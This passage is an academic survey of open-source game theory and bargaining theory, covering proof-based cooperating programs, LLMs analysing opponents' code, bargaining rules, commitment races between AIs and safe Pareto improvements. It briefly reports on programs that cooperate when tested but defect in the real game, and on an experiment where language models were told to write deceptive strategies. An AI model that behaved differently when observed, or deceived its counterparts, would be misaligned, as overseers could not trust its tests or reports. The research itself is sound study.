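3. The formal system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves that S would be true if S had a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

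*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains the theorem, which can seem to produce a proof from nothing, using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence does have a proof. The system can then prove that it has one, and so can prove that both programs will cooperate. The programs will find that proof and cooperate. Thus, if the sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate, which is what the sentence says. This reasoning proves the sentence, so both programs do cooperate.

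Mutual defection doesn't arise the same way, because FairBot never searches for proofs of defection. Since FairBots search for proofs about each other's behaviour, they can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. Their program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but not with unconditional cooperators.

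The second check needs a stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof of something false. This means assuming that FairBot's axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms can't prove their own consistency.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program there could be another that cooperates with everyone else and defects against that one. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. They answered "no, not yet", mainly because real agents don't exchange perfectly reliable source code and the proofs might take impossibly long to find.

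### Surprises and open problems

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so Critch and colleagues studied a version of FairBot, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, and around 95 per cent guessed that they would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

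The mirror-image program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a high enough limit on proof length defect against each other, because Löb's argument lets them prove mutual defection. This happens even though CUPOD seems kinder and never exploits anyone.

Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions. If two organisations cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to expect defection, opening their books could lead each to expect defection and so defect itself. They advise institutions to adopt policies like DUPOC's before becoming more transparent. The warning is sensible, but organisations don't search for proofs, and how closely they resemble these programs is an open question.

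Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. In the running game, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results by computer.

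According to Levine, it is still an open question how high the search limit must be for two proof-searching programs to cooperate. Trying every possible text in order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, though Critch and colleagues point out that programs could save nearly all of this time by trying a known proof first. Some pairings are harder still, because one program must prove that the other's search will fail. That proof may be longer than any the other program's search covers, and Duclaux and colleagues show that some outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

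### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can switch to any action without changing what the other observes, the equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. A player can observe a great deal about another and still have no grounds for trust, if it would have observed the same things had the other been about to defect. Testing a program has the same limit, since a program that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in the test and defect in the game.

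They then ran simulations with eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. With small exceptions, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the most cooperative equilibrium and in the populations that emerged when successful programs spread. Under full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. These results depend on which programs are available. When they added two more, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

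For a long time, reading an opponent's program had little practical use. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three entries ignored it and played at random. Large language models have made reading an opponent's program much more useful. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when all the names in the code were meaningless.

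If agents could recognise dispositions this well, with *p* at 88 per cent and *q* at 12 per cent, constrained maximizers would do better than straightforward maximizers once they made up about 16 per cent of the population. But the models had an easier task, because they didn't have to tell conditional cooperators from unconditional ones and nobody had written the code to fool them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other, and each model could read its opponent's last program before writing its next. They told some models to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of the cooperative type was stable, but so was one of the deceptive type. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, plain payoff maximizers took over. In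 both games, the programs analyzed each other's code much less after the first round of submissions. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they turned to simple rules like tit-for-tat, so repetition probably contributed as much to the cooperation there as transparency did.

Glass had players write their strategies in plain language instead of code. A language model read both players' strategies and decided whether one player would share 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The winner among the nine strategies shared with exactly those who would share in return. Always sharing and always taking finished in the last two places, and both were weakly dominated.

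Two of the other strategies took opposite approaches to free riding. One refused to share with anyone who shared with takers, so it punished unconditional cooperators. The other protected them by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations, about 80 per cent ended with the punishers established and the unconditional cooperators practically extinct. In the rest, the protectors won and the unconditional cooperators survived.

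The winning strategy's success depended partly on the judge. When two players would each share only if the other would, their documents are consistent with both sharing and both taking. Cooperation and defection also both seemed consistent for two FairBots, but here no theorem determines which outcome follows. The language model acting as judge chose sharing. A more suspicious judge could have had both players take everything, given the same two documents.

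## How would rational agents divide the gains from leaving anarchy?

Agents who trust each other to keep an agreement still have to settle its terms. If two armed neighbours have 80 units of goods between them in anarchy and would have 200 after disarming, many ways of dividing the extra 120 would leave both better off. Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a division. The rules sometimes give different answers, but the result can depend even more on what each side would get without an agreement.

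### Two rules for dividing the gains

A *bargaining problem* consists of a set of feasible outcomes, which are all the combinations of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing, and a *disagreement point*, which is the payoff each party gets if they fail to agree. A party's gain is its payoff under the agreement minus its disagreement payoff.

In 1950 John Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. It should be efficient and treat the parties alike when their situations are alike. It shouldn't depend on the units we use to measure each party's payoffs. And removing options the parties would not have chosen shouldn't change their choice. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. At that outcome, any change that raises one party's gain by 10 per cent lowers the other's by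 at least 10 per cent.

Critics mostly dispute the last condition, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with *monotonicity*. Roughly, if new options raise the most one party can get for every amount the other might get, that party shouldn't end up with less. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

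Nash's rule can violate monotonicity. Suppose two parties can reach (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) or any lottery among these, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule picks (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes possible, the second party can get more than before at any positive payoff for the first. Yet Nash's rule now picks (100, 70), so the second party's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give each party about 77.

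The two rules also differ when one party can use only a limited amount. Suppose the parties' shares can add up to at most 100, the second party can use at most 50, and disagreement gives both nothing. Nash's rule would give them 50 each without the limit, and it still does with the limit, which removes only outcomes the rule wouldn't have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for the first party and 50 for the second. Each therefore gets two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 for the first and 33 for the second.

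Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, gives the same answer when there are two parties. Each party's concession is the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and the rule picks the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. At (50, 50), the first party gives up half of its possible gain and the second gives up nothing. At (67, 33), each gives up a third, and any other division would make one of them give up more.

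It's hard to say which rule is more rational. The second party can argue that amounts it could never use shouldn't count against it, while the first can object to making the whole concession. Rejecting Nash's disputed condition doesn't settle the matter, because Mariotti derives Nash's rule without it in *Fair Bargains*. He instead uses a principle of justice under which one division is better than another if it gives everyone more, possibly after the parties swap places.

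### Why the starting point can matter more

Suppose disarming yields 200 units in total, while anarchy yields 60 for A and 20 for B. If the parties can divide the total freely, both rules split the gain equally. Each party gets 60 more than in anarchy, so A ends up with 120 and B with 80, and A keeps the 40-unit lead it had in anarchy.

Now suppose each party would produce 100 units if neither took from the other. If the starting point is (100, 100), there is no gain to split, and neither party owes the other anything. In this example, replacing one rule with the other made no difference, but changing the starting point moves 20 units from A to B.

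The difference can be much larger. In the guns-and-butter example with unequal productivity, A would make 400 units and B 100 if property were secure. In anarchy, A can expect about 83 and B about 167. Splitting the gain from leaving anarchy equally gives A about 208 and B about 292, so B gets most of the goods even though A makes four fifths of them.

### Bargaining from anarchy

Buchanan thought bargaining has to start from anarchy. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people who both want a single scarce good. Each puts effort into taking and guarding it until further effort is no longer worthwhile. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution". Neither person has any rights at this point, but both know what they can expect without a contract, and he argues that they can't start negotiating until they know this. What each then gets by contract depends partly on their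 bargaining skill.

In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan denies that people start with a special claim to what they produce. But he thinks they might agree to let everyone keep their own products, because that rule is simple and familiar. In the example above, both parties would accept it, since 100 is more than either gets in anarchy. Buchanan's theory therefore allows (120, 80) but doesn't predict it. In the guns-and-butter example, B would need compensation to accept the rule.

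Buchanan also thought the contract was always open to renegotiation. Pierre Lemieux suggests in an Econlib essay that the rich may therefore offer reforms when they notice that others would now do better by returning to anarchy.

*Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023) argues that Buchanan's approach gives slaveowners a veto over abolition, which is the most serious objection to it. Buchanan reasoned that if some people were strong enough to kill others, the weak might agree to work for them in exchange for slightly more than bare subsistence. He meant this to explain oppressive institutions, not to justify them. But he also held that reforms need the consent of everyone whose rights they change. Slaveowners might accept compensation for abolition, as they did in Britain's territories in 1833, but they could also hold out and prolong the violence of slavery.

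In 1988 Buchanan replied to a similar criticism from Gauthier. He argued that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that the slave has no feasible independent life because of the master's power. The reply is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it lets a party improve its position by destroying the other's alternatives. Meadowcroft would add a right to leave any arrangement, to separate real agreements from those that last only because of force. This right would protect the weak, but a master would lose by granting it and so has no reason to agree.

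### Bargaining without the fruits of predation

Gauthier wanted to keep the gains from predation out of the bargain. His *proviso* forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. They may make others worse off only to avoid becoming worse off themselves than they would have been without the others. If A's advantage in anarchy comes from seizing B's goods, A can't use it in bargaining, and the two start from (100, 100).

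As in his example of masters and slaves, Gauthier argues that rewarding predation encourages more of it. Koons illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 3 if neither preys on the other and 2 if both do. If successful predation improves a side's bargaining position, a lone predator gets 4 and its victim 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides prey on each other and get 2. If predation brings no bargaining advantage, it only wastes resources, so both can refrain and get 3 instead of 2.

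But Koons points out that people can avoid this waste without adopting Gauthier's starting point. They could work out what each person would get in anarchy with only their natural abilities, ignoring any weapons or training they have acquired. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the naturally strong could still demand more, so A could still ask for 120 if A's advantage is natural. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a reason to ignore arms, but not natural strength. Koons's alternative is also difficult to apply, because people would have to agree on how an imaginary conflict would turn out.

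The proviso also has odd results when people get in each other's way. Suppose one person fishing alone in a lake would catch 30 fish, but two people would catch only 20 in total. The proviso seems to let the stronger of the two take most of the catch, because he is only trying to avoid ending up with less than he would have caught alone.

A more basic problem is that A gets 20 units less from Gauthier's starting point than from anarchy. B can refuse to accept less than 100, but A can just as well refuse to accept less than 120. Gauthier's argument for refusing unfair terms doesn't show which of them is right, because A and B disagree about which terms are fair.

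Rationality alone probably doesn't pick out either starting point. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) argues that when such conflicts recur, each party does best to accept whatever division it expects the other to insist on, as long as this beats fighting. In the example, this could be any division of the 200 units that gives A more than 60 and B more than 20. If both know who is stronger, that knowledge may draw their attention to a particular division, but a custom of equal shares might do the same.

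### A guaranteed minimum

Moehler argues that peace won't last under Nash's rule if it leaves some people without enough to live on, because they will take what they need by force. Under his *stabilized Nash bargaining solution*, everyone enters the bargaining with at least a minimum standard of living, if there are enough disputed goods to provide it, and the parties divide the rest according to their bargaining power. Moehler defends this as a principle of justice for societies whose members disagree deeply about morality.

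Messina and Wiens formalize the proposal. Suppose the minimum is 50 in the example where anarchy gives A 60 and B 20. B first gets 30 of the 200 units to reach the minimum. Nash's rule then divides the remaining 170, with disagreement payoffs of 60 for A and 50 for B. A ends up with 90 units and B with 110, including the first 30.

The weaker party comes out ahead because this version counts the guarantee twice, as a payment to B and as an improvement in B's bargaining position. If the guarantee only raised B's disagreement payoff to 50, with the full 200 still to divide, the result would be (105, 95).

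Messina and Wiens argue that purely self-interested parties would have no reason to adopt the guarantee. Under Nash's ordinary rule, B would get 80, well above the minimum. B therefore has no need to fight, and A has no reason to give up more.

The guarantee does matter if the parties have less to divide. Suppose the total is 100, anarchy yields (60, 10), and the minimum is 30. Nash's ordinary rule gives A 75 and B 25, which is below the minimum. With the guarantee, as Messina and Wiens calculate it, A gets 55, less than the 60 A would get by fighting. They prove that whenever Nash's rule leaves the weaker party below the minimum, the stronger party would rather fight than accept the guarantee.

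But their proof depends on counting the guarantee twice. If the guarantee counts only once, by raising B's disagreement payoff from 10 to 30, A gets 65 and B gets 35. A would get only 60 by fighting, so it should accept the guarantee if B would otherwise fight.

Moehler's proposal can therefore work on this simpler reading, but only in a narrow range of cases. With these payoffs, the total must be between 90 and 110. Below 90, A would rather fight than leave B with 30, and above 110, B gets at least 30 anyway. A must also believe that B would fight rather than accept 25, although fighting would bring B only 10. That is plausible if B can't survive on 25 and so has little to lose, but much less plausible if B can.

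### Which moral aims can a contract serve?

Moehler's problem is part of the more general question of how much a contract can help the weak if the strong are free to refuse it. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) studied contracts that add rewards and fines to a game. Such a contract must lead self-interested agents to an outcome that is as good, by some moral standard, as the best one in the original game. It can't pay out more than the game produces, and it must leave every agent at least as well off as they would expect to be without it.

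If the aim is to make the total payoff as large as possible, they show that a suitable contract exists for every game. The outcome with the largest total always produces enough to give all the agents what they would have got anyway, and any surplus can go to whomever the contract names. Fines then keep the agents from choosing anything else. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, making a lone defector pay the cooperator more than 1 point is enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In the assurance game, a lone attacker must pay its victim more than 2 points. (The payoffs in their proof wouldn't make peace the better choice in every case if the agents expected war, but larger fines would, so the theorem still holds.)

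No moral aim that sometimes prefers a smaller total has the same guarantee. Suppose the aim is to help whoever is worst off, and one agent alone chooses between an outcome worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other agent, and an outcome worth 4 to each. The agent can get 10 without a contract, so it won't accept a contract that gives it less. Neither outcome produces more than 10 in total, so any contract it would accept leaves the other agent with nothing.

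When the agents would not reach the largest total on their own, a contract can usually advance other aims by giving the surplus to whoever should have more. But the improvement may be tiny. Suppose the agent in the last example can also choose (9.9, 0.2), which has a total of 10.1. Left alone, it would still choose (10, 0). A contract could therefore give the worse-off agent 0.1, while the fairest outcome would give it 4.

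In the disarmament example, a contract can divide the 200 equally because A would get only 60 without it. If A could expect 130 in anarchy, B could get at most 70. A contract can produce equal shares only if nobody expects more than an equal share without it.

These results depend on several strong assumptions. Agents must be able to transfer payoffs to each other, as they would money, and must know in advance how the game would go without a contract. Something must collect the fines, though Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that software could do this for artificial agents. The contract must also include everyone or no one, which rules out smaller alliances.

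### Groups that do better alone

With three or more agents, some may do better by making a separate deal. In an example from Koons, any two of three agents can get 1 each by working together, and an agent alone gets 0. All three together can choose among several outcomes, including (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1.5), (5, 5, 0), and any split that gives one agent 4 and the other two 1 each.

In later papers, Gauthier held that people may not claim so much that the others would do better without them. Each agent can then claim at most 4, since the other two could get 1 each without that agent. Gauthier's rule selects (2, 2, 2), which gives each agent half of this maximum.

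But suppose the first two agents agree to bargain as a bloc. They are now sure of 1 each, and they can claim up to 5 each because the third agent would get nothing without them. At (2, 2, 2), they would get only a quarter of their possible gain. The same rule therefore selects (3, 3, 1.5), which gives them half of their possible gain and the third agent three eighths of its own. By joining forces before the talks, the bloc's members each get 1 point more than they would at (2, 2, 2).

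Koons sees this as a model of majority tyranny and thinks rule by a few can arise in a similar way. A ruler first makes a deal with a small inner circle, which then bargains from a position of strength with the army and officials. Together they can impose terms on everyone else.

Sometimes no division is safe from such alliances. Suppose any two of three agents can seize 100 units and share them as they like. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50, and so on without end. A division would be stable only if every pair already had at least 100 between them. That would require at least 150 units in total, but there are only 100. Game theorists use the term *core* for the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by itself, and in this example the core is empty.

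Koons expects disputes over the formula and the starting point to matter less as a society grows. Each new member usually adds less than the one before, and competition should eventually give people roughly what they add. But large blocs can prevent this competition. Koons suggests that people might agree to ban blocs because they fear ending up outside one. He admits that in a society with deep ethnic, religious or linguistic divisions, this argument won't persuade a dominant group that is confident of staying in power.

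### People with nothing to offer

If people get roughly what they add, someone who adds nothing gets nothing. Suppose A has 100 units with or without B, and B can't produce anything or harm A. A keeps all 100 units if they fail to agree, so Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give B nothing. Gauthier's proviso doesn't change the starting point, because A hasn't taken anything from B. Moehler's argument for a minimum doesn't help B either, because B can't threaten the peace.

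When agents bargain from anarchy, those who can harm others do better than those who can't. Hobbes avoided the hardest cases by assuming that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. But infants, many people with severe disabilities, and animals can't bargain or fight, and future generations can't do anything to people alive today. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals, the unborn, and some people born with severe disabilities.

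Including the weak in the total payoff doesn't guarantee their protection. Suppose A can gain 3 points by doing something that makes B lose 50. A contract that maximizes the total would prevent this, but A would agree to it only if B transferred at least 3 points to A. If B had nothing to transfer, it would get no protection.

People with nothing to offer may still be protected if someone else cares enough to help them. A parent can insist that a deal protect their child, but the protection will depend on how much power the parent has, and some people have nobody to speak for them. Moehler intended his principle only for conflicts between people who share no moral ideals. As Messina and Wiens explain, he thinks people who share ideals, such as fairness, have reason to follow more demanding rules. Such rules could protect people with nothing to offer, but the reason for following them would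 no longer be mutual advantage alone.

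## What can bargaining guarantee to agents who disagree about fairness?

Two agents can each have a reasonable view of what is fair and still end up fighting because their views differ. In the disarmament example, A and B can share 200 units if they agree, but get only 60 and 20 respectively in anarchy. Because they favour different starting points, A considers (120, 80) fair and B considers (100, 100) fair. If A won't take less than 120 and B won't take less than 100, they stay in anarchy and together get 120 units less than they could have shared.

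### Incompatible demands

Neither side has necessarily reasoned badly. Suppose each must choose its demand without knowing the other's, and gets what it asked for if the two demands total no more than 200. A can safely demand 100, since B never wants more than 100. Demanding 120 works only if B settles for 80. If A thinks the chance of this is *q*, its expected payoff from demanding 120 is 120*q* + 60(1 − *q*), or 60 + 60*q*, which is more than 100 when *q* is above two thirds. B can safely demand 80, but should demand 100 if it thinks A is more than three quarters likely to settle for 100.

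If A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to settle, and B thinks A is 80 per cent likely to settle, both will insist, because insisting is the best choice given what each believes.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) that even extremely capable agents might make incompatible demands. They might start from different assumptions, or take different shortcuts when they can't work everything out, and could then expect different things of each other.

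### Races to commit

An agent can avoid guessing by moving first. If A can bind itself to demanding 120 and prove this to B before B has committed to anything, B has to choose between accepting 80 and getting 20 in anarchy, so it does best to accept. A could even demand 179, because B would still prefer 21 to 20.

B has the same opportunity, so each side has a reason to commit first, even if it hasn't yet learned much about the other's situation. The danger is that both will commit before either finds out what the other has done. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs some time to verify whether the other has done so. Both may lock in the demand during this delay, and then neither can back down.

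Each AI could try to avoid conflict with an escape clause, demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might leave the clause out for fear that the other would see it and exploit it by demanding more.

Transparency helps programs cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can make this problem worse, because a program's threats are convincing when others can see that it can't back down.

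### Accepting unfair terms without rewarding greed

An agent that refuses all terms it considers unfair will never reach a deal with anyone who sincerely disagrees about fairness. If it gives in, others have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an agent accept unfair terms only if the other side also does worse than it would have under fair ones.

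In his example, both sides get 8 points without a deal, and an agent thinks that 12 each would be fair. The agent shouldn't accept 9 while the other side gets 14, because anyone who could predict that it would accept would never offer it more. Now suppose the other side sincerely thinks that 11 for the agent and 13 for itself would be fair. Accepting those terms would reward the other side for its opinion. A deal that gives the agent 10 and the other side 11 wouldn't, since the other side could have had 12 by agreeing to equal shares. The other side can also accept this deal, because the agent gets less than the 11 it could have had on the other side's terms.

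To find such a deal, each side lists outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. At each step down the list, both sides get less. A and B could use these lists, with A's payoff first:

| A's list | B's list |
|---|---|
| 120, 80 | 100, 100 |
| 110, 78 | 98, 90 |
| 100, 76 | 96, 80 |
| 95, 75 | 95, 75 |

The lists meet at (95, 75). This wastes 30 of the 200 units, but it's much better for both sides than anarchy.

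Agents don't benefit from exaggerating what they consider fair. If B claimed that (90, 110) was fair and made concessions at the same rate as before, the lists would meet at (82.5, 72.5). B would lose 2.5 units and A would lose 12.5.

B could do better against this A by adopting A's idea of fairness and taking 80. But if others knew that B would do this, they would have reason to demand even more than A does. As with narrow compliance, holding out for fair terms benefits an agent only if enough others adjust their demands to what it will accept.

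In a reply to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers fair for it. In the example, A would get 100 and B would get 80, so both would do better than at (95, 75). But B would get 80 whatever it claimed, so it could say that A deserves only 70 without losing anything, and could threaten to do so. Others in the discussion noted that even a tiny penalty for skewed claims would make B lose something by doing this, and that agents who can read each other's decision procedures might need hardly any penalty.

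### How often to refuse

The same principle works when one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, the responder thinks 5 each is fair, and the proposer wants to keep 6.

Rather than always accepting or always refusing, the responder can accept with a probability *p* that makes the demand unprofitable. The proposer expects 6*p*, and could have had 5 by making a fair offer. Demanding 6 is therefore a mistake if 6*p* < 5, so *p* should be just under 5/6. Larger demands call for more frequent refusals:

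| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 |

The proposer can't expect to get more than 5, whatever it asks for. The responder still reaches most deals when the disagreement about fairness is small.

These figures assume that the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. Yudkowsky warned that an agent must take the other side's alternatives into account. If the proposer could get 2 units elsewhere after a refusal, and the responder still thought 5 each was fair, *p* would have to be below 3/4 for trying to keep 6 to earn the proposer less on average than an even split.

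The rule deters only proposers who know about it before they settle on a demand, so it doesn't help against someone who has already committed to keeping 6. The responder also has to stick to the rule after the offer arrives, when each refusal means giving up 4 units.

Refusals can also do great harm. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would be worth −50 to each. One thinks 50 each is fair, and the other demands 60. To make demanding 60 worse for the second country than accepting 50, the first would have to refuse slightly more than one time in eleven, and every refusal would start a war.

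### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

Agents could reduce this loss by agreeing that, if they fail to reach a deal, they will do something less destructive than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever would have happened without the change.

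Two sides, A and B, could commit to holding a lottery whenever they would otherwise have gone to war over a territory. If both know that A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning the war, the lottery gives A a 60 per cent chance of getting the territory. Each side has the same chance as in a war, but nothing is destroyed. If they would have reached a deal anyway, they keep that deal. They can accept this commitment without agreeing on what is fair or how likely a war is.

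An AI could also protect itself against threats by giving its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new target that the successor cares about slightly more than what the AI originally valued. Enemies would then have reason to threaten the new target, and carrying out such a threat would not damage the original goals. This works only if the successor gives in to threats exactly as often as before.

Both ideas take each side's demands as given, but agents may demand more if failure does them less harm. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and each can either be firm and demand 60 or be flexible. Two flexible sides get 50 each. A flexible side gets 40 against a firm one, and two firm sides fight a war that leaves each with −50. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each is firm 10 per cent of the time, war breaks out 1 per cent of the time, and each side averages 49.

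Now suppose they replace war with an outcome worth 0 to each. If they go on bargaining as before, each averages 49.5. But if they adjust to failure being less bad, each will be firm 20 per cent of the time, and their demands will clash 4 per cent of the time. Each then averages 48, so they would have been better off keeping the threat of war.

For this reason, agents may agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if the others' demands don't rise as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Under the second, which is stricter, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only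 50 per cent without the prospect of a less harmful conflict. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

Agents also usually have more than one safe Pareto improvement to choose from. A might accept only a lottery that reflects its 60 per cent chance of winning a war, while B might accept only a fair coin toss. If both insist, they go to war because they can't agree on which lottery should replace it.

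### A floor under the bargaining

Macé and colleagues tried to show that agents can avoid the worst conflicts without first agreeing on a particular safe Pareto improvement. Their article summarises their technical paper from the same year and explains the idea with a game called Costly War. Two countries can divide a territory worth 100 in any way they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that gives each an average payoff of −50.

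Countries A and B each commit to a bargaining strategy before seeing the other's. A may believe that B will very probably give in, but only if A demands everything and threatens war otherwise. A's best strategy is then to make that threat. If B believes the same about A, both make it and they go to war.

The proposed guarantee is the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. In Costly War, every division of the full 100 units is efficient, including those that give A or B nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). The countries could reach it by leaving the territory empty. The minimum is higher in some other games. If two people with different favourites must agree on one of two meeting times, and each gets 3 from their favourite and 1 from the other, the minimum is (1, 1).

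Suppose first that both countries agree to treat (0, 0) as the result of failed bargaining and keep their demands unchanged. If the demands are compatible, nothing changes. If they aren't, each country gains 50. Neither is rewarded for being stubborn, since a country that fails to reach a deal gets no more than it would by surrendering the whole territory.

But Macé and colleagues didn't want to assume that the players agree to anything in advance. They turned to program games, where a player can submit a *renegotiation program*, which starts with an ordinary bargaining strategy. If two such programs would reach an inefficient outcome like war, they compare the other outcomes each would accept and switch to one that is better for both players.

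If each program named only one alternative, the two would often name different ones. Each program therefore names a set of acceptable outcomes, called its *renegotiation set*. The programs then choose an outcome from the overlap between the sets, such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players. Suppose A will accept anything that gives B at most 20, and B will accept anything that gives A at most 30. The best outcome in the overlap is (30, 20), which wastes half the territory's value but is far better than war. The players need to use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. Macé and colleagues think the players can easily agree on one, because a player can make up for an unfavourable rule by changing its set.

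Renegotiation sets don't guarantee the floor of (0, 0) by themselves. Suppose A accepts only outcomes that give B −10 or less, and B accepts anything that gives A at most 40. They will settle on (40, −10), which is worse for B than surrender.

Adding (0, 0) to its set wouldn't always help A. Against this B, the overlap would then contain both (40, −10) and (0, 0). Neither is better for both players, so the programs might choose (0, 0), and A would get 0 instead of 40. But A would gain from adding (0, 0) against a tougher B that accepts only outcomes giving A at most 0 and B at least 0, because otherwise there would be no overlap and the two would go to war.

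A's set therefore has to depend on B's program. A first works out what would happen without any additions. It then adds outcomes that are at least as good for itself and at least meet its own floor. These outcomes can raise B's payoff only if B would otherwise be below its floor, and then only up to that floor. B does the same. The table shows how this works in the two cases, with A's payoff first.

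| Result without additions | A adds | B adds | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, −50 | 0 for B, 0 or more for A | 0 for A, 0 or more for B | 0, 0 |
| 40, −10 | 0 for B, 40 or more for A | 40 for A, 0 or more for B | 40, 0 |

In the first case, A gains 50 if B has added a matching outcome and loses nothing if B hasn't. In the second, A keeps its 40 units while B gets 10 more. Adding these outcomes never seems to hurt A, as long as B doesn't respond by accepting less. The same reasoning applies to B, and if both follow it, neither can end up below the floor.

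A has a reason not to offer more. If it also added outcomes that gave B 30, B might drop every outcome that gave it less than 30, and A could lose the outcomes it likes best. Macé and colleagues show that, under some beliefs, the players have no incentive to guarantee each other anything above the floor.

### The assumptions and the flaw

The argument requires that players can make conditional commitments and that everyone knows these commitments are credible. Players must also know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, though Macé and colleagues expect the result to extend to players with private information. Each player must commit independently, without treating their own choice as a sign of what the other will choose. Players must also add an outcome when doing so makes no difference to what they expect to get.

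The most controversial assumption is that nobody expects punishment for adding the extra outcomes. Macé and colleagues originally called this assumption mild, because B would gain nothing by accepting less from an A that had offered it only the floor. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in this reasoning. A's program offers the floor no matter how B bargains, so B has less to lose by bargaining harder.

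Suppose B can settle for 20 or hold out for 60, and thinks holding out has a 50 per cent chance of success. If failure means war, holding out is worth 5 on average, so B should settle. If failure means the floor, holding out is worth 30, so B should hold out, and A may lose the deal it would otherwise have had. A therefore has a reason not to offer the floor.

The flaw affects the argument for one of the assumptions, but the guarantee still follows mathematically from them. A flaw there matters as much as one in the proof if the result is meant to show what rational agents would do. In July 2026, the article's description of its assumptions about beliefs changed from "mild" to "arguably strong".

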